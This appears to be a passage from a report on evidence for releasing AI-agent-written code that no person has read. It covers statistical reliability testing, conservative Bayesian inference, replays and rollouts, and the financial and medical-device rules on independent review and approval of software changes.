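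Finally, a failure that nobody notices counts as a success, as does a wrong answer that matches a wrong expected value. If staff or tests detect only a fraction *d* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*d* × *n*). If they notice one wrong dose in ten, the hospital needs 40 years of use without a detected failure instead of four. If they would never notice a particular kind of error, no period without a detected failure is evidence that the error is rare.

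### Targets that testing cannot reach

Some software has to fail so rarely that ordinary testing could never prove it does. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

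Few banks or hospitals need to meet that target for a single program. Butler and Finelli also found that testing becomes much more practical when a system receives inputs slowly but testers can run it quickly. They kept the same target and assumed that each test took a tenth of a second.

| How often the system receives an input | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
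| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 16 months |

A dose calculator belongs towards the slow end. A computer that takes a tenth of a second per dose calculation could run 3 million in three and a half days, so the hospital doesn't have to wait four years for enough calculations.

But someone or something must decide whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli also note. A pharmacist who spent one minute on each of 3 million doses would need about 25 years of full-time work. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini concluded that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so a more important source of doubt was whether the test oracle, the means of judging each answer, could be trusted. A second program could supply the answers, but it might share the first one's mistakes. The statistics therefore strengthen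 the case for an independent specialist to settle the dosing rules before the tests run.

Their 1993 paper also calculates what a clean record predicts for someone with no other evidence about the software:

chance of no failure in the next period *t* = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

Here *t*₀ is the length of the clean record. After four clean years, the chance of another four is 50%. To be 95% sure of one more clean year, the hospital would need 19 clean years first.

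Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. After 40 failures in one command-and-control system, testers had needed about 22 hours of running for each hour of average time between failures. After 130 failures, they had needed about 70 hours. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. AI agents can run many more tests than people could in 1993, but their testing has the same diminishing returns.

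Regulators have responded to these limits differently. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that Western aviation regulators accept evidence of good development practice instead of statistical proof that software faults are rare. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good development and independent checks, including statistical testing. The British approach seems better for a dose calculator, where running millions of tests is practical.

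### Adding evidence from before release

Most software has some evidence in its favour before anyone uses it. Bayesian inference starts with a probability based on that evidence, called the prior, and updates it as the software's record grows. But to set the prior, an assessor normally has to state how likely every possible failure rate is, and few people can justify such a detailed judgement.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who states only what the evidence supports, such as a 50% chance that the software has no dangerous faults. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

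Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give an example with one clean year of operation. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty version would get through a year without failing. After one clean year, the chance of another is:

(0.5 + 0.5*x*²) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5*x*)

If *x* is zero, a faulty version would already have failed, so the software must be sound and the chance of another clean year is 100%. If *x* is 1, the faults never cause a failure, so the chance is also 100%. The chance is lowest at *x* = 0.41, where it is 83%. If the prior probability that the software is sound is 90% instead of 50%, the lowest chance is 97%.

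The best statistical argument for formal proof is that it is one of the few ways to get evidence, without years of use, that software is probably free of faults. Someone who knows only that the software ran for a year without failing can be just 50% confident that it will do so for another year. Evidence that it is probably free of faults raises that confidence to 83% or 97%.

A proof does not show that the specification is safe for patients, so the prior should also take into account a pharmacist's independent check of the specification. It is hard to say whether the prior should be 50% or 90%. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

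A supplier could base the prior on its past projects instead. If a method has succeeded in all of *n* similar projects and there is no other evidence, the 1993 paper puts the chance that it will succeed again at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give a 92% chance, but only if the new project resembles the old ones and the supplier can show that the old ones succeeded.

Supporting Salako and Muhammad's claim about the next 46 uses takes 4,602 failure-free uses under the simple assumptions, but 46,861 under one of their conservative versions. Running that many tests still takes little time or effort if the program is fast and has a good oracle.

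The method can also use an old version's record as some evidence that a new version is reliable. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an assessor who was 99% sure that an old system failed less than once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that its replacement was no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate of the replacement was 11%, because the assessor's doubts left open the possibility that it would always fail. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case figure was about 0.1%.

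More testing could not bring the rate below 0.1% unless the assessor had some reason to think that both systems might be free of faults. A bank that has agents rewrite its ledger should therefore not assume that the old ledger's good record applies to the new one, but it can combine that record with a modest number of new tests.

Similar reasoning applies when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) studied a self-driving car that moved from winter to summer conditions. In their example, with 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 clean runs in winter were worth about 120 in summer. A hospital that buys a calculator with a clean record elsewhere should likewise give that record some weight, but far less than full weight.

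### Replays, parallel running and gradual rollout

A bank can replay last year's transactions through its new software and compare the results with the old ledger. The replay tests the software on billions of real inputs, including the year-end entries that a week of live use would miss. If the old ledger deferred revenue correctly, the comparison would also show that the agent's code booked the customer's entire annual fee in December.

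A replay that produces no differences puts a 3/*n* bound on how often the two systems disagree. It does not limit how often both are wrong, because they may contain the same mistake. When the systems do differ, someone who knows the accounts must decide which one is right. A new accounting rule may have no old results to compare with. Replays therefore support releasing unread code when it replaces a trusted system and should produce the same results, but they give much less support when the rules are new.

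Hospitals can also replay old prescriptions, but records do not capture everything. A list of past treatments would not have reproduced the fast typing that triggered the Therac-25 fault. Records also may not show whether a warning was needed. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that if a car brakes and nothing happens, braking may still have been unnecessary. Similarly, if a prescribing system blocks an order and the patient recovers, staff still don't know whether the order was dangerous.

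The same study found that if logs record failures but not their type, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. A hospital should therefore record false alarms separately from missed dangers.

In parallel running, the old and new systems both process live work but staff use only the old one's answers. This tests the new software on current patients without exposing them to its mistakes. One hospital would still need four years to collect 3 million doses, but 20 similar hospitals could do it in 75 days if they all ran the same version.

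In a gradual rollout, the new software handles a small share of cases first, which limits the harm from a bad version but also means that evidence builds up more slowly. At 1% of the ledger's postings, the new software would handle 3 million in 30 days. At 1% of the hospital's doses, reaching the same number would take about 400 years. A small rollout in a hospital can therefore reveal common faults but cannot show that rare ones are absent.

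Bishop and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference to work out how fast a rollout can safely grow. With a prior of 92% that the software has no dangerous faults, a clean record supports 95% confidence that about five times as much future use will also be free of dangerous failures. After two clean months on one ward, a hospital could continue there for ten months or move to ten similar wards for one month, then use the larger record to justify the next step. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that confidence in a new type of airliner grows similarly, with a small early fleet providing evidence for a larger one.

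The calculation depends heavily on the prior and assumes that the software and the way people use it stay the same. If the prior is too optimistic, the first patients bear the risk. A hospital should therefore complete its replays and parallel running before rollout.

### Errors that can and cannot be undone

Reconciliation raises the share of ledger errors that staff notice, so a record with no known errors is stronger evidence that errors are rare. If that share rises from 10% to 90%, the same number of postings with no known errors gives an upper bound on the error rate that is one-ninth as high. Reconciliation also gives the bank a chance to correct a posting before anyone relies on it.

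A bank can make more of its errors reversible by holding outgoing payments until reconciliation is complete. Ten wrong postings a day may then require only ten correcting entries. For small postings that staff reconcile every day, replay and gradual rollout can provide good evidence for releasing code that no person has read. The case for releasing such code is weaker when payments leave the bank immediately, or when errors agree with the bank statement, as the December fee did.

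A wrong dose can be corrected only until someone gives it to the patient. Monitoring after that may protect later patients, but it is too late to help this one. A hospital should therefore have a separate system or a pharmacist check the dose before anyone gives it.

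## What financial rules require of a software change

A bank that wants to release ledger code no person has read must satisfy its auditors and regulators. US financial reporting rules require effective controls but mostly let the company choose them, and no statute requires a second person to approve each change. Rules on trading systems are stricter about human responsibility, and EU law requires whoever approves a change to be independent of the people who request it and carry it out.

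### Sarbanes-Oxley and the second approver

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports and take responsibility for its internal controls. Section 404 requires management to assess every year whether the controls over financial reporting work. At most larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Both sections assign these duties to people, but neither mentions program code, code review or a second approver.

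The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 comes slightly closer to requiring human verification of a software change, because it requires public companies to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. But management can give that authorisation in general terms, and the requirement covers transactions rather than the software that records them.

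The requirement for a second approver comes mainly from auditing practice, under the principle of separation of duties, which means that nobody should be able to both make a change and release it alone. According to KPMG's *IT controls and ICFR* (2024), poor change management often becomes a material weakness because developers also have access to the live system. A material weakness is a flaw in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go unnoticed. KPMG also found that deficiencies had increased as companies gave developers more freedom to release their own changes. An AI agent that can write, approve and release code has the same freedom and works much faster.

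Auditing practice can constrain a company almost as much as a statute. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of US public companies. Under its *AS 2201*, an auditor who finds even one material weakness in a company's controls must issue an adverse opinion, which investors can read.

The same standard leaves room for alternatives when a small company has too few accounting staff to separate duties, and directs the auditor to evaluate whether the company's other controls are effective. A large bank could not claim a shortage of staff, but the principle is useful to it. The auditor has to judge whether the controls would prevent or detect a serious error, and a second signature is only one such control.

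### How an auditor decides that a control works

An auditor tests whether a control would prevent or detect significant errors or fraud if people followed it as designed. The auditor also tests whether it operated as designed and whether the person performing it had "the necessary authority and competence". A review of ledger changes could therefore fail if the reviewer approved them without understanding the accounting, even if they signed every form.

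AS 2201 also covers automated controls. It generally treats them as less risky than controls a person performs, provided that the company's general IT controls work. These general controls govern who can change programs, who can access them and how the computers run.

An auditor can carry last year's test of an automated control into this year, using a method called benchmarking, after verifying that the control has not changed and that the general IT controls are still effective. This method works well for a fixed gate, because the same program gives the same result on the same code, but poorly for an AI reviewer, because its supplier may update the model and a small change in its instructions may alter its results.

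Benchmarking also makes weak change control expensive. Suppose a ledger has 40 automated controls that the auditor tested last year. If the auditor trusts the company's process for approving changes, they may only need to confirm that the controls are unchanged. If an AI reviewer approves every change and the auditor does not trust it, the auditor may have to test all 40 again, and some of the money saved on human review would go toward the extra audit work.

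Under AS 2201, an auditor cannot infer from a lack of known errors in the accounts that a control works, although a clean record can influence how much testing the control needs. Six months of postings without a reported mistake would therefore not prove that the AI reviewer was effective.

Amendments to auditing standards published in the Federal Register (2024) put more emphasis on information technology controls when auditors assess evidence, but they do not settle who must approve code. They apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

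A separate package of PCAOB standards takes effect on 15 December 2026, whatever the company's financial year, after a twelve-month postponement (PCAOB, 2025). Its main standard, QC 1000, governs how audit firms control the quality of their own work. Prickett (2026) reports in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation comes* that the SEC approved late amendments to QC 1000 in November without moving the date. The package also includes *AS 2901*, which covers what auditors must do about deficiencies they find in an audit after issuing the report. These standards may make auditors more careful about accepting unfamiliar evidence.

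### When a company relies on AI output

Most US companies assess their controls against a framework from COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) extends that framework to AI. The guidance is not law, and the audit firm Deloitte warns in *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* against treating it as a "prescriptive rulebook". But auditors must use the same framework as the company's management, so the guidance is likely to influence what auditors ask for.

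The most useful idea in COSO's guidance is reliance, which occurs when management depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. In COSO's first example, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents and a manager approves the posting from the AI output alone, so the company relies on the AI. In the second, the AI only suggests matches, and the person responsible repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the result, so the company does not rely on the AI.

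A company that relies on AI needs the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting. It must document the model version, instructions and settings, explain how it chose its samples, and show how it resolved exceptions. A company that uses AI without relying on it may need less evidence.

By this definition, a ledger program does not create reliance just because an agent wrote it, since it is ordinary code once in use. An AI reviewer's approval does create reliance if the company offers it to the auditor as evidence that the change was checked. The company therefore needs better records about the AI that approves the code than about the AI that writes it.

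COSO's guidance recommends "independent validation steps (human or automated)" when companies release AI-related changes, and lists comparison between independent models as one way to check AI output. However, ordinary change management is outside the guidance's scope, and in its example of AI-assisted programming, a human programmer reviews the code. COSO also calls for human corroboration in proportion to the risk. A bank could cite the guidance to support an automated check, but not to justify removing human review from high-risk changes.

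Audit firms may also interpret reliance differently. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes it as depending on AI output without sufficiently repeating or independently validating the work. Under that wording, a strong automated check might be enough to avoid reliance, but in COSO's example a person repeats the work. Deloitte advises companies to agree early with their auditors on what evidence will be sufficient.

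One of COSO's cases resembles the December fee in reverse. An AI process recorded monthly expenses based on past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stopped recording that supplier's monthly expense. Staff noticed when they compared the month's figures with what they expected, but the omission delayed the accounts and contributed to a correction the following month. The company added automatic alerts for changed patterns and also had a controller, a senior accountant, review the logic at each monthly close.

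### Card payments

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) binds companies that handle card data, mostly through their contracts with banks and card networks. Under Requirement 6.2.3, they must review custom software for security vulnerabilities before release and correct any they find. The review must check the code against secure coding guidelines, but it can be automated.

Requirement 6.2.3.1 adds conditions only for companies that choose manual review. The reviewer must know both code review and secure coding and must not have written the code, and management must approve the change before release. "Management" can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code. The unofficial reference site WithPCI reproduces the text, including a note that reviews may be manual, automated or both.

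Oddly, a company that asks a person to read the code must find a second qualified person and get a manager's approval, while a company that uses only an automated scanner has to do neither. The rule is still defensible, because fatigue and loyalty to colleagues don't affect a scanner and, according to the note, human reviewers work best on small amounts of code.

Even if a company automates the review, other parts of PCI DSS still require authorised parties to approve each change to a live system. They also require the company to separate roles between development and live systems. Because the standard is about protecting card data, software could pass its review and still incorrectly record a full year's fee as December revenue.

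### Trading systems, DORA and bank supervisors

The SEC's 2010 market access rule applies to brokers that send orders straight to an exchange. They must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that are clearly wrong in price or size, regardless of who wrote or read the code. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. The SEC's first case under the rule was against Knight Capital, whose unwanted orders continued after an account passed its limit.

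Under a rule from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, anyone with primary responsibility for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares must register as a securities trader, which involves an exam. An AI agent cannot register, so a brokerage needs a qualified person in that role, though that person does not have to read every line of code.

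EU rules for investment firms go further, requiring a person chosen by senior management to authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. A designated person must also review any material change to the live trading environment, in proportion to the size of the change. This is the clearest requirement for human approval among these rules, but the person can base the decision on test results and other evidence instead of the code.

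The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their computer systems in a controlled way. More detailed rules under the act require mechanisms to keep the function that approves a change independent of the functions that request it and carry it out. They also call for source code reviews that test the code while it runs and analyze it without running it.

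DORA therefore emphasizes independence more than whether the checker is human. A bank could reasonably argue that an AI reviewer meets the independence requirement if the bank's risk department runs it, but not if the developers can edit its instructions.

American bank regulators' information security guidelines include separation of duties for staff who handle customer information or have access to it. A bank must adopt this measure only if it considers it appropriate.

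Guidance on model risk calls for more independence. US bank regulators' 2011 guidance called for informed people outside the development team to challenge each model, defined as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates. Software that estimates loan losses fits this definition, while software that posts a known payment generally does not. Britain's bank regulator has had similar principles in force since May 2024, and encourages banks to consider applying them to complex rule-based calculations that affect important decisions.

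| Rule or guidance | Does a human have to act on the change? | Does the checker have to be independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No, though executives certify the reports | No rule for code changes |
| AS 2201 | No, if an automated control is effective | Usually in practice, with alternatives possible |
| COSO guidance | In proportion to risk | Yes, but the check can be automated |
| PCI DSS, automated review | Not for the review, but authorised parties approve the release | Not for the review |
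| PCI DSS, manual review | Yes, a reviewer and a manager | Yes, from the author |
| US market access rule | No, though the chief executive certifies the controls | No rule for code changes |
| EU rules on trading algorithms | Yes, a designated person | No express rule for this person |
| DORA | No express rule | Yes, from those requesting and making the change |
| 2011 US model risk guidance | Yes, for models | Yes, from the developers |

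### An agent writes a posting change and another approves it

Suppose a public company sells year-long contracts for 12,000 each. One AI agent rewrites the code that spreads each fee over the year, a second approves the change, and the pipeline releases it on 1 December. The company signs 500 customers that day. In January, its auditor, who considers an error of 2 million significant, asks for evidence that the company controls changes to its ledger.

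The auditor would probably begin with a complete list of the year's changes, taken from the release system so that the developers cannot leave any out. For this change, the company should be able to produce the request, the specification, the test results and the exact version released. Because the company relies on the second agent's approval, it should also have that agent's model version, instructions, settings and comments, and a record of how any objections were resolved.

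Someone must also have given the second agent the authority to approve ledger changes, and the auditor needs to know who can alter its instructions. If the first agent or its developers can alter them or release code without approval, the duties are not actually separate. BDO recommends checking whether a company's reviews of user access include its AI agents, which may have accounts in the accounting system that nobody thinks to review.

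The auditor must then find out whether the second agent's review catches errors. Under AS 2201, repeating a control is stronger evidence than inspecting documents, and asking people about it is not sufficient. The auditor could give the agent 20 test changes with known errors, including one that books the whole fee in December. If the agent approves nine of them, which is close to the miss rate of the best reviewer in the Django study, its approval is too unreliable to be the only control.

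The auditor could report a material weakness even if this change was correct and the accounts were right, because the severity of a weakness depends on what could go wrong. For the December fee described earlier, booking the full amount at once would overstate revenue by 5.5 million.

Another control could make the weakness in the approval process matter much less. Suppose an accountant has already defined a monthly revenue check that flags any total difference above 50,000. The check is precise enough to catch an error of 5.5 million, and the company could rely on it if the agents cannot change it and the auditor finds that it works.

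The company could also have an accountant choose a sample of contracts, work out that each should show 1,000 of revenue on 31 December, compare that figure with the ledger and sign the record. This is close to COSO's example of non-reliance. The work might take an hour or two and wouldn't require reading any code. For most posting changes, it would be better evidence than a programmer's signature, because it tests whether the ledger follows the accounting rule.

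### What companies have done so far

Financial firms are already struggling to review the code they produce. *Safeguarding Operational Resilience in the Era of AI-assisted Coding* (Bulda and Degtiarenko, 2026), published by the World Federation of Exchanges, cites a 2026 survey of regulators, financial institutions and AI vendors by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Loss of human oversight ranked third among the risks of AI, mentioned by 51% of respondents. According to the survey report, software engineering is the financial industry's most mature use of AI, and the volume and speed of AI-written code make manual review "increasingly ineffective".

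Bulda and Degtiarenko respond that developers in regulated firms should produce code no faster than they can consciously review all of it. This would protect oversight but give up much of the speed that makes agents attractive. Both work for Exactpro, a software testing company, and the Federation does not necessarily share their views.

They also cite a survey of 200 technology leaders by the software company CloudBees. Although 92% expressed confidence in AI-generated code, 81% had seen more problems linked to it in live systems. Respondents disagreed about who would be accountable for a serious failure, with answers ranging from the developer who submitted the code to the chief technology officer. A public company needs to decide who is accountable before its audit, because a control without a clear owner is hard to defend.

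Most of the companies that have openly dropped human approval for some changes sell software. Vercel lets an agent approve low-risk changes but still has people review changes that affect payments or data integrity. Mirage has explained how it fits its process to SOC 2, in which an auditor tests a company's own controls against general criteria such as security. A company can make automated approval one of those controls, then show that it ran on every change.

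That is a useful precedent, but a SOC 2 report is not an opinion on controls over financial reporting. If a bank's ledger runs on a supplier's system, the bank's auditor needs evidence that the supplier's relevant controls worked, and under AS 2201 a report that only describes them is not enough. Neither Vercel's account nor Mirage's shows an auditor accepting an AI approval as the only check on code that posts to a ledger.

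A bank that wants to follow them could begin with changes that cannot affect a posting, such as the wording on a screen, and use structural gates to show that the ledger code is untouched. Before the first release, it should agree with its auditor on what evidence to keep, because an AI reviewer's settings may be impossible to reconstruct a year later.

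## What health rules require of clinical software

Health regulators ask what software is for and how badly it could hurt a patient. Their main rules are the same whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code, and none requires a person to read every line. But they leave important decisions to people, such as which risks are acceptable and whether the evidence is good enough for release.

### Which software counts as a medical device

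A dose formula can fall under different rules depending on where it runs. It is part of a medical device, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, when it runs inside an infusion pump, but it may be outside device law when it runs in a calculator on a pharmacist's computer.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed most patient-record systems from US device law, along with some clinical decision support, which is software that advises on diagnosis or treatment. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the Act. Decision support falls outside device law only if it meets four conditions:

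- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as the patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision about a patient.
- It lets that professional check the basis for its advice, so they need not rely mainly on the software.

A calculator that shows a pharmacist the patient's weight, the formula and the maximum dose could meet all four conditions. The last condition relies on the pharmacist instead of the regulator to catch errors. That is reasonable for a short formula that anyone can redo by hand, but the studies of code reviewers suggest that people check less carefully once a tool has usually been right.

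| Software | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Program inside an infusion pump | FDA quality rules, and usually FDA review before sale | Medical Device Regulation, and an outside body's assessment |
| Decision support that shows a professional its basis | Outside device law if it meets all four conditions | Usually a medical device if it informs one patient's treatment |
| System that only stores and displays records | Mostly outside device law | Outside device law, with rules on data exchange and logging from 2029 |

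The supplier of a record system that falls outside device law has fewer legal duties, but the system is not necessarily safer. It can still cause harm, for example by showing one patient's allergies in another's file.

### Safety classes and risk management

IEC 62304 is the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. The current edition was published in 2006 and amended in 2015. The manufacturer assigns each software system to a class according to the worst harm it could contribute to.

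| Class | Worst harm | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, or no unacceptable risk after counting safeguards outside the software | Plan the work, write requirements, test the system, control versions and resolve reported problems |
| B | An injury that is not serious | Also document the architecture, verify each unit of code, test how the units fit together and analyse how the software could contribute to a hazard |
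| C | Death or serious injury | Also write and verify a detailed design for every unit and its interfaces, and apply stricter criteria to the code |

*First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, a report on software for checking a radiotherapy unit, says that class B software takes much more time and money than class A. Manufacturers therefore have a strong incentive to justify a lower class.

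A clean record doesn't help manufacturers justify a lower safety class for their software. The Johner Institute, which advises device makers, says they must assume a 100% probability of software failure when they choose the class. *Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices* explains that safeguards outside the software do count. If a dose calculator could contribute to a fatal overdose, it belongs in class C. A separate limiter in the pump might reduce the worst remaining harm to a minor injury, which would put the calculator in class B.

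A hospital procedure, such as a pharmacist's check of each dose, can also count as an outside safeguard, so having a person check the result can reduce the work the manufacturer must do on the code. The manufacturer should first measure how many wrong doses the pharmacist catches.

Even in class C, the manufacturer chooses how to verify each unit, and much of that work can be automated. An agent can also write the detailed design in minutes, but as with tests, it should do so before the code exists so that the design doesn't repeat the code's mistakes.

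Risk management follows another standard, ISO 14971. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and severe the harm from each would be, and decides which risks are acceptable. It then adds safeguards, confirms that they work, and keeps looking for new hazards after release. It should change the design if possible, add an alarm if not, and rely on a warning in the manual only as a last resort. To prevent dosing errors from weights entered in pounds, a function that accepts only kilograms is therefore better than a warning to nurses.

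An agent can suggest hazards and may identify some that a tired team would miss. But ISO 14971 requires competent people to carry out risk management and top management to set the policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. That policy reflects a judgement about patients' safety that can't be made by testing the code.

The FDA's new quality regulation requires manufacturers to document a risk management process and keep records of it, as Joseph Tartal of the FDA describes in *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*. Following ISO 14971 is a common way to meet this duty in the United States, but the standard is not itself law, and the FDA has explained that the regulation does not incorporate it.

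The second edition of IEC 62304 may not be published until 2029. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the committee had received almost 1,500 comments on its first draft and was preparing another. It expects the final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps a year later. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), updated in October, still places the revision at the committee stage, so Critical Software, an engineering company, is probably wrong to say that the final draft stage began in May 2026.

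The draft second edition of IEC 62304 would replace the standard's three classes with two levels. Level I essentially replaces class A, and Level II replaces classes B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). The draft would also extend the standard to other health software, which could include many products that device law does not cover. Its AI guidance is optional and concerns products that contain AI, so it would not settle how to check ordinary code that an AI agent wrote.

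### Independent review in US device rules

The FDA's best-known advice on independent checking is in section 4.9 of its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002): "When possible, an independent evaluation is always better, especially for higher risk applications." The section suggests hiring an outside firm or using employees who took no part in the design but know enough to judge it.

This is guidance, so it does not bind the FDA or manufacturers. A company may use another approach if that approach satisfies the law. An inspector could not cite a company merely for ignoring section 4.9, but could ask what evidence it had instead.

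Other parts of the document support much of what automated pipelines do and some of the objections to them. The FDA recommends that testers work independently of coders, that teams define expected results in advance, and that testing draw on both programming expertise and knowledge of how people will use the software. It also warns that testing alone is usually not enough to show that software is fit for use, and it suggests other methods, including code inspection, which it calls very effective.

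The FDA's guidance also advises analysing the effect of even a small change on the whole system. The FDA examined 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software failures. In 192 of those, the defect was introduced when someone changed the software after its first release. The figures are old, but they support the advice. A team whose agents make 30 changes a day would need to automate most of that analysis or release the changes in batches.

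Until February 2026, US law explicitly required every design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. The new regulation, which incorporates ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers, dropped that explicit requirement. The FDA confirmed the change in *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024).

ISO 13485 instead requires representatives of the functions concerned and other specialist staff to take part in the review. The FDA lets companies choose the participants and considers the requirement flexible enough for them to balance staffing against "the important contribution of independent review". A small company could now hold a review with only the project's own specialists, whereas the old rule would have required someone less involved.

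The old and new rules both refer to people, so an AI reviewer could not conduct the design review alone. But a design review differs from a code review because its participants examine requirements, hazards and test results, and may never read the code. Tartal adds that manufacturers must review and approve each design change, and verify or validate it as appropriate, before implementing it.

Device makers may face a stricter rule under IEC 60601-1, the safety standard for electrical medical equipment such as infusion pumps. The person with overall responsibility for validating a pump's programmable system must be independent of the design team, and no designer may be responsible for validating their own design. This comes close to requiring independent human verification, although the validator can rely on tests and trials without reading the code.

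### Software that checks other software

A manufacturer that uses an AI reviewer to approve changes to a device also needs evidence that the reviewer works. The 2002 guidance described a legal duty to validate any software that automates device design or testing. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) explains how much evidence manufacturers need for such tools when they support production or the quality system.

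That guidance does not cover validating software in the device itself. A manufacturer can use it for the system that tracks complaints or controls a factory oven, but not to justify lighter checks on the dosing code in a pump.

Process risk depends mainly on whether a tool's failure could foreseeably lead to a quality problem that makes the device unsafe. The FDA compares two systems that order manufacturing materials and deliver them to the production line. In the first, a qualified person checks the materials before use, so a mix-up should not reach a patient and the process risk is not high. The second system checks the materials itself, without a person checking them first, so the process risk is high.

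A tool that only passes code changes to a human approver is fairly low-risk. An AI reviewer that decides alone whether dosing code is acceptable would probably be high-risk, because the FDA generally puts software in that category if it judges a product with little or no human review. The manufacturer could still use the reviewer, but would need to validate it thoroughly, for example by planting faults in code and checking whether it finds them.

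### Whether evidence can make AI-written code acceptable

*How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, argues that AI-written code need not keep a device from being cleared. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in plain language and accepting an AI's code with little or no editing. Innolitics reasons that human-written code does not comply with the rules by itself either. The manufacturer has to supply evidence about what the code does, how it could cause harm, and how the team tested it.

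The essay imagines cardiologists who used an AI model to write a prototype that looks for early heart failure in data from a wearable heart monitor. It works well on their test data but has no error handling or documentation. Innolitics would keep the core of the prototype and take five steps:

1. Work with the cardiologists to specify the input, the output and the required accuracy.
2. Analyse hazards, such as corrupted data or a false alarm, and choose a safeguard for each.
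3. Build a wrapper, which is code around the prototype that rejects bad input, handles crashes and blocks results outside the expected range.
4. List the outside libraries the prototype uses, and replace any that are insecure or outdated.
5. Test the whole system, including unusual cases, and link each requirement to a safeguard and a passing test.

People make decisions throughout. The cardiologists must say how many missed cases they could accept, and someone must judge whether a false alarm is only a nuisance or could lead to a harmful treatment. Innolitics also requires review and sign-off of every AI-generated change, even if it has passed its tests. The essay therefore supports using AI to write code far more than it supports releasing code that nobody has read.

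Its central claim is largely right. IEC 62304 sets out the work a manufacturer must do and does not restrict who or what writes the code. Innolitics notes that many companies once thought the FDA would accept only projects that fixed every requirement before coding began, yet the agency has cleared devices from teams that work in short cycles. But people wrote and reviewed most of that earlier software, so the precedent shows that the FDA accepts new ways of organising work but is little evidence that it would accept code no one has read.

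More seriously, the wrapper cannot detect a plausible result that is wrong, although it can stop a crash or an impossible result. If the prototype misses heart failure in patients with an irregular heartbeat, the wrapper will still accept "no sign of heart failure" as a valid output. Finding that error requires test data from such patients, and a cardiologist has to think of including them. The test data must also be new to the prototype, as with StrongDM's holdout scenarios.

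Treating the prototype as a black box would also be difficult in class C, where the manufacturer must document and verify the design of every unit inside it. Innolitics does later review and repair the code, but the more of it the engineers have to understand and correct, the less time they save by keeping the prototype.

The case is hypothetical, and the essay names no cleared device with AI-written code. Innolitics sells this work and offers guaranteed clearance for some products, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic. The usual US clearance means the FDA found a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The agency normally reviews documents without receiving the code, as Innolitics acknowledges, so it relies on the manufacturer to ensure the documents describe the code accurately.

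### AI inside the device

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that contain generative AI, such as a language model that suggests treatment. The paper does not cover ordinary device code that an AI agent wrote. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper is neither guidance nor policy, and formal guidance could be years away.

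The paper proposes rating risk by how independently the AI acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA is considering competence tests loosely modelled on those for doctors, because a generative AI device may accept too many different inputs for traditional testing. This reason does not apply to a dose calculator, which accepts a few numbers within known limits.

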